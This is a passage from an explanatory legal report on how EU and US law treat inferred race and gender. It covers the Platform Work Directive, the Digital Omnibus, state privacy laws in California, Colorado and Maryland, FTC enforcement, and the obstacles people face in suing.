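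Article 7(1)(e) would not stop the same app from estimating that a rider is a woman because she works only during school hours. The GDPR would still require a legal basis for the estimate, and discrimination law would still forbid the app to give her worse shifts because of the estimate. Inferring that she was pregnant would probably count as inferring her state of health, which the directive forbids.

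The ban applies from the start of recruitment and covers self-employed riders as well as employees. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for a serious breach of the GDPR. The directive also says platforms should not rely on riders' consent to process their data, because riders often can't refuse without damaging their position.

A model that gives better shifts to certain postcodes may disadvantage an ethnic group without anyone using the data to infer ethnicity. Article 7 probably doesn't cover such a model because of the words "to infer", but under the *Meta* judgment, the GDPR applies whatever the company's aim.

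The ban also has no exception for bias checks. The directive calls for platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, including effects on equal treatment at work. A platform could not have its shift-assignment software estimate riders' ethnicity from their surnames, even to check whether that software gave an ethnic minority worse shifts. A separate audit tool that plays no part in decisions might be lawful, but the directive doesn't explicitly allow one.

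Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only four did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*): Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries, without Lithuania. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million.

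Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency. The Czech Republic has one and expects its main provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, as Szabová (2026) explains in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. A directive does not bind private companies until a state passes its own law, so riders in most of the EU can't yet enforce Article 7 against an app company and have to rely on the GDPR.

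### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would change both the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act changes deal with a side effect of strict privacy rules. These rules make racial bias harder to measure than gender bias, because only an estimate of race needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, process special category data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They could use it only if other data, such as synthetic records, would not work, and they had to delete it afterwards. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission proposed extending this permission to all AI systems and to the companies that use them. A bank that buys a scoring model could then use such data to check the model for racial bias.

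The EU's data protection authorities recommended tighter limits, allowing such checks only when strictly necessary and when the bias could cause sufficiently serious harm, according to Mondaq. Parliament approved the AI Act changes in June, according to its announcement, *AI Act* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the wider permission as in force, but gives the start date as 2 February 2025, before the Commission had proposed the change. The first chapters of the AI Act began to apply on that date, so the tracker may have used the date for the chapter that contains the new article.

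*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out that EU law requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not specify a method. It is also unclear whether permission to use the data for this check would help a delivery platform, since the Platform Work Directive forbids the inference without exception.

The GDPR changes are still under negotiation. One would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in AI systems. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* distinguishes this from the AI Act's permission, which concerns deliberate use. A Council of the EU paper explains that the GDPR exception would apply only if the company was not aiming to process special category data. It therefore would not cover a compliance team that runs BISG to look for racial bias, but it might cover a lender whose training data happened to reveal race, if the lender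 took suitable precautions.

A draft that leaked shortly before the proposal would have limited most of Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact directly, undoing much of the Court's case law on partners' names and pharmacy orders. The Commission dropped that idea but still proposed a narrower definition of personal data. The member states rejected that definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). But according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states want to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards.

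Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February. The final text could still change considerably. For its *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments tabled in Parliament.

The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. If a company could reject drivers' requests as an attempt to gather evidence for a lawsuit, drivers who suspect that its app has guessed their ethnicity would have a harder time finding out.

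## Does US privacy law protect a race or gender that was inferred?

US privacy law protects an inferred race in some states, but it gives an inferred gender very little protection anywhere. Congress has never passed a general privacy statute, so protection depends on the state and the kind of company that made the inference. In California, people can see what a company has inferred about them. Colorado usually requires consent before a company infers someone's race, and Maryland forbids most such inferences even with consent. But none of these three states lists sex as sensitive data, and only California's law covers employees.

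### No general federal law

The latest attempt at a federal privacy law is the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill introduced in the House in April 2026. Like bills from 2022 and 2024, it ran into a dispute over whether a national law should replace stronger state laws. In late September, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quoted a privacy specialist who called the chance of any such law passing this year "vanishingly small". Nineteen states have comprehensive privacy laws in effect, and four more will follow in 2027 or 2028, according to Downs Rachlin Martin's *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act*.

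Some industries have their own federal privacy laws. Lenders are subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which mainly requires them to keep customers' data secure, explain how they share it and let customers refuse some kinds of sharing. A lender that guesses an applicant's gender from her working hours and tells nobody outside the company has probably not violated the Act.

State laws rarely fill this gap. Colorado and Maryland exempt financial institutions subject to the federal Act, and California exempts the data that the Act covers. In June, Delaware's legislature voted to narrow its exemption, according to Inside Privacy's *State comprehensive privacy law round up* (2026). For now, state rules on inferences matter more for shops, apps and some employers than for the lender with the hours column.

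### California: a right to see the guess

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a right to know what personal information a company holds about them. The Act counts an inference as personal information if it meets two conditions, which the state's Attorney General and a deputy explained in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022). First, the company must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the Act lists, which include names, addresses, purchases and employment records. Second, it must use the inference to build a profile of the person, which means predicting something about her.

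The second condition excludes some routine processing. A company might work out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel, then delete the code. In Bonta and Lee's view, the company would not have to disclose the code. If it used the code to estimate her race for marketing, it would have to disclose the estimate.

It makes no difference whether the company made the guess itself or bought it. Companies had argued that disclosing their inferences could reveal trade secrets, but Bonta and Lee answered that the Act requires a company to disclose only the inferences its algorithm produced about a person, not the algorithm itself. A customer could therefore learn that a shop has recorded her as "probably Black" without learning how it reached that conclusion. If a model used her postcode as a stand-in for race without estimating her race, she would see only the model's final score.

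A person may not be able to make a company delete its guess about her race or gender. Bonta and Lee rely on the fact that the right to know covers information collected "about" a person, not only information collected from her. The right to delete covers information collected *from* her, so the same reasoning suggests the company could keep its inferences. She can ask the company to correct an inference that is wrong.

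California voters added extra protection for sensitive information in 2020. This category includes racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, union membership, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. Bonta and Lee treat gender as ordinary personal information. A company can use sensitive information without consent, but people can, with some exceptions, tell it to stop using the information for purposes they would not reasonably expect.

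This right to limit use does not apply when a company collects or processes sensitive information "without the purpose of inferring characteristics" about someone. For example, customers cannot use this right against a photo-printing company that only prints their pictures, even though the pictures show their skin colour. They can use it if the company sorts them by apparent race to target advertising. European regulators make a similar distinction, and a company with a model like Lender B's can again reply that it inferred nothing.

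Employees and job applicants have had the same rights as other Californians since January 2023, when an exemption for most employment data expired. From January 2027, companies that let software make hiring or promotion decisions with little human involvement must also notify the people affected and explain the software's logic on request. But individuals can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, so they depend on the Attorney General and the state's privacy agency to enforce everything else.

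### Colorado and Maryland: limits on making the guess

Colorado regulates inferences about race before a company makes them. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company uses to indicate someone's racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. Sex and gender are not on the list. In one of the department's examples, web browsing data that may not be sensitive in general become sensitive when a company uses them to infer that someone is gay. The department's *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules*, from October 2025, kept that example.

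A company must obtain consent for these inferences, with one narrow exception set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*. It can do without consent from people over 13 if it meets all these conditions:

- a reasonable person would find the purpose obvious from the context;
- the company deletes the inference within 24 hours;
- it shares the inference with nobody, including its own contractors;
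- it uses the inference and the underlying data only for the purpose it disclosed.

This exception probably wouldn't cover a clothing shop that used BISG to check whether its discounts favoured white customers, even if the shop deleted the estimates overnight. Few people who buy a jacket would expect the shop to estimate their race.

Colorado lets people see a wider range of inferences, including guesses about their gender. As in California, a company must give a person the inferences it has linked to her if she requests them. But it does not have to ask her before guessing her gender.

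Maryland's law was stricter than Colorado's when it took effect in October 2025. Companies may collect or use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to provide something the customer asked for, and they may not sell it. The Maryland General Assembly (2026) then extended the definition of sensitive data to anything a company infers and uses "to indicate" a listed trait. The amendment took effect on 1 July. Paul Hastings' *New state privacy rules require businesses to assess high risk activities* calls the provision notably broader than most state frameworks.

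Maryland's list of sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin and "status as transgender or nonbinary", but not sex, so an app handles sensitive data when it guesses that a user is transgender but not when it guesses that she is a woman. The same law also forbids companies to use personal data to discriminate unlawfully in providing goods or services, and that ban covers sex. The ban has an exception for companies that test themselves for discrimination, but the exception applies only to the ban, so it may not allow a company to infer race for such a test when filling the customer's order doesn't require it.

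| | California | Colorado | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an inferred race sensitive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is an inferred sex sensitive? | No | No | No |
| Main limit on inferring race | The person can object to some uses | The company needs consent, with a narrow exception | The inference must be strictly necessary for what the customer requested |
| Does the law cover employees? | Yes | No | No |
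| Does it cover lenders? | Not for data under the federal Act | Mostly not | Mostly not |

The words "used to indicate" in Colorado's and Maryland's rules clearly cover BISG, but probably not a pricing model that has merely learned to rely on postcodes.

### The Federal Trade Commission's location cases

Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In December 2024, the FTC used this power against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, two companies that sold data on people's movements.

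Mobilewalla got much of its data from online advertising auctions, where companies bidding to show someone an advertisement receive information about that person's phone. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla kept this information even when it lost the auction. It linked phones to places and put the phones' owners into groups for advertisers, such as women who had visited pregnancy centres. In 2020, it analysed the racial backgrounds of people at protests over the killing of George Floyd. Gravy Analytics bought location data from other suppliers and sold lists of people based on inferences about their health, politics and religion.

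The FTC accused both companies of unfairly selling sensitive location data and of using data without checking that people had consented. It also treated the inferences as a separate wrong, accusing Gravy Analytics of unfairly selling sensitive inferences and Mobilewalla of unfairly targeting people based on sensitive characteristics.

Both companies settled. With limited exceptions, the orders forbid them to sell or use data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship. Gravy Analytics' list also includes services for people of a particular racial or ethnic background. Mobilewalla may no longer keep data from advertising auctions for purposes other than taking part in them. The orders would stop Gravy Analytics from selling data showing that a woman visited a Korean community centre, but they would not apply to a shop that guesses from her surname that she is Korean.

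The FTC is unlikely to bring the charges about inferences again. Andrew Ferguson, then one of five commissioners, supported the charges about collecting and selling location data without consent but dissented from those about sorting people by sensitive characteristics. He argued that the statute does not limit what conclusions a company may draw from lawfully obtained data. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two of the commissioners who had supported the inference charges. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that he could, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Only two commissioners remain, both Republicans.

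Ferguson's distinction is easier to apply to location data than to a name. If a company secretly tracks someone through her phone, she can complain about how it got the data. But when a customer types her surname into a shop's order form, her only complaint is about what the shop inferred from it, and Ferguson thinks Section 5 doesn't cover that.

### "Unfair" no longer includes discrimination

On 7 August 2026, the FTC also rejected every kind of discrimination claim under Section 5, including claims of intentional discrimination, in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. The agency will still bring disparate treatment claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

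The FTC first treated discrimination as an unfair practice in 2022, in a settlement with a group of car dealers. It now argues against doing so, mainly on the grounds that Section 5 lacks the features of a discrimination law. The section doesn't list protected groups or sectors such as housing or credit, and it doesn't specify how a defendant could justify a difference in outcomes. No court ruled on the FTC's earlier theory, because the companies settled. But in 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected a similar theory from the CFPB, whose statute uses almost the same words.

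This is a reasonable reading of an old and general statute, but it means customers would have to rely on state law if a shop inferred their gender and charged women more. No general federal law prohibits that. The FTC acknowledges that its statement does not override state laws or bind anyone.

In the statement, the FTC also calls BISG one of several "dodgy statistical methodologies" because officials who use it must infer people's race before they can infer discrimination. BISG does make errors, but the FTC objects to using its estimates as evidence against companies and does not say that estimating a customer's race invades her privacy.

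The policy doesn't affect ordinary privacy cases. If an app promised never to infer its users' race but inferred it anyway, the FTC could still call the promise deceptive.

### Can the person sue?

Someone who learns that a company has guessed her race or gender usually has to rely on older privacy law, which judges developed to address snooping and gossip. Even if a statute gives her a right to sue, federal courts will hear her case only if the company's conduct caused her concrete harm.

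In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the credit reporting company TransUnion had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and labeled anyone whose name was on it a potential match. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of this label. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 people could sue over the label because TransUnion had sent it to other businesses, but that another 6,332 could not because it had stayed in TransUnion's files. A guess about race that a shop never uses or shares is much like the labels that TransUnion never sent.

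But a guess causes concrete harm once a company uses it to refuse someone a job or charge her more. She may also be able to sue in state court, since the federal rule on harm does not bind state courts and some are more lenient. Neither point helps much when someone objects only to the guess itself.

She must also find a legal wrong that fits. The main privacy torts require either an offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs or publicity about private facts. In Dwyer v. American Express (1995), cardholders complained that the company analysed their purchases, sorted customers into groups such as "Rodeo Drive Chic" and rented out the lists. An Illinois appeals court found no intrusion, because cardholders had voluntarily given the company the information by using the card.

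Courts have since been more receptive when people did not know that a company was collecting their data. In 2020, the federal appeals court for the western states let users sue Facebook for tracking their visits to other websites after they had logged out. The court considered how much the combined data could reveal, as well as how Facebook had obtained them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search" after police had worked out a suspect's movements from imprecise phone records. *Carpenter* limits only the government, but its reasoning supports the view that inferring something can invade privacy as much as observing it. An applicant who wrote her weekly hours on a form still has a much weaker claim than a Facebook user who was tracked without her knowledge after logging out.

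A company can also argue that the Constitution protects its right to draw conclusions. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescription records for marketing without the doctors' consent. The Court said that creating and sharing information counts as speech. On that view, a state that forbids a shop to estimate a customer's race from her surname is restricting the shop's speech.

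But Vermont had singled out drug marketing while letting many others use the same records, and the Court suggested that a broader privacy law might survive. In 2021, an Illinois judge allowed a case against Clearview AI to go ahead under the state's biometric privacy law. Clearview had made digital faceprints from public photographs online and argued that analysing them was protected speech. The judge accepted that speech was involved but found that the state could still require consent.

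Refusing someone a job because of a guess about their race or gender is conduct, so a free-speech defense is unlikely to succeed. Maryland's rule is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it can forbid a company to make the guess even if nobody acts on it.

### An employer's gender score

Suppose a large retailer's analytics team has payroll records that identify employees only by number. The team uses each employee's weekly hours to compute the probability that the employee is a woman, so anyone who works 25 hours a week gets a score of 65%. The personnel department almost certainly has every employee's sex on file already.

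In California, the score is personal information because the team derived it from employment records and uses it to predict a characteristic. An employee can ask to see it. She can't use the right to limit the use of sensitive information, because the state's list of sensitive information doesn't include sex. Her best argument is the rule that a company's use of data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected them, or to another purpose that it has disclosed and that fits the context. Staff record their hours so that the retailer can pay them. Checking pay or promotions for bias might be an acceptable second purpose, but the personnel department could do that far more accurately with the recorded entries for sex, so the retailer would struggle to show that it needs the score. Only public officials could enforce this rule.

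Colorado's and Maryland's privacy laws would not apply, because they exclude people acting as employees. Section 5 protects consumers, and the current FTC is unlikely to object to an inference from lawfully held records. A tort claim would probably fail for the reason given in *Dwyer*, and a federal court would see no concrete harm in a score that nobody uses. If the retailer bought the score from an outside company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act might let the employee see and dispute it, but the Act does not cover an employer's analysis of its own payroll.

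The result in California would be different if the team estimated ethnicity from surnames or guessed from an employee's reduced hours that she was pregnant, because both inferences would be sensitive information. In most states, though, the employee's main protection is Title VII, which applies only once the retailer uses the score in a decision about her job.
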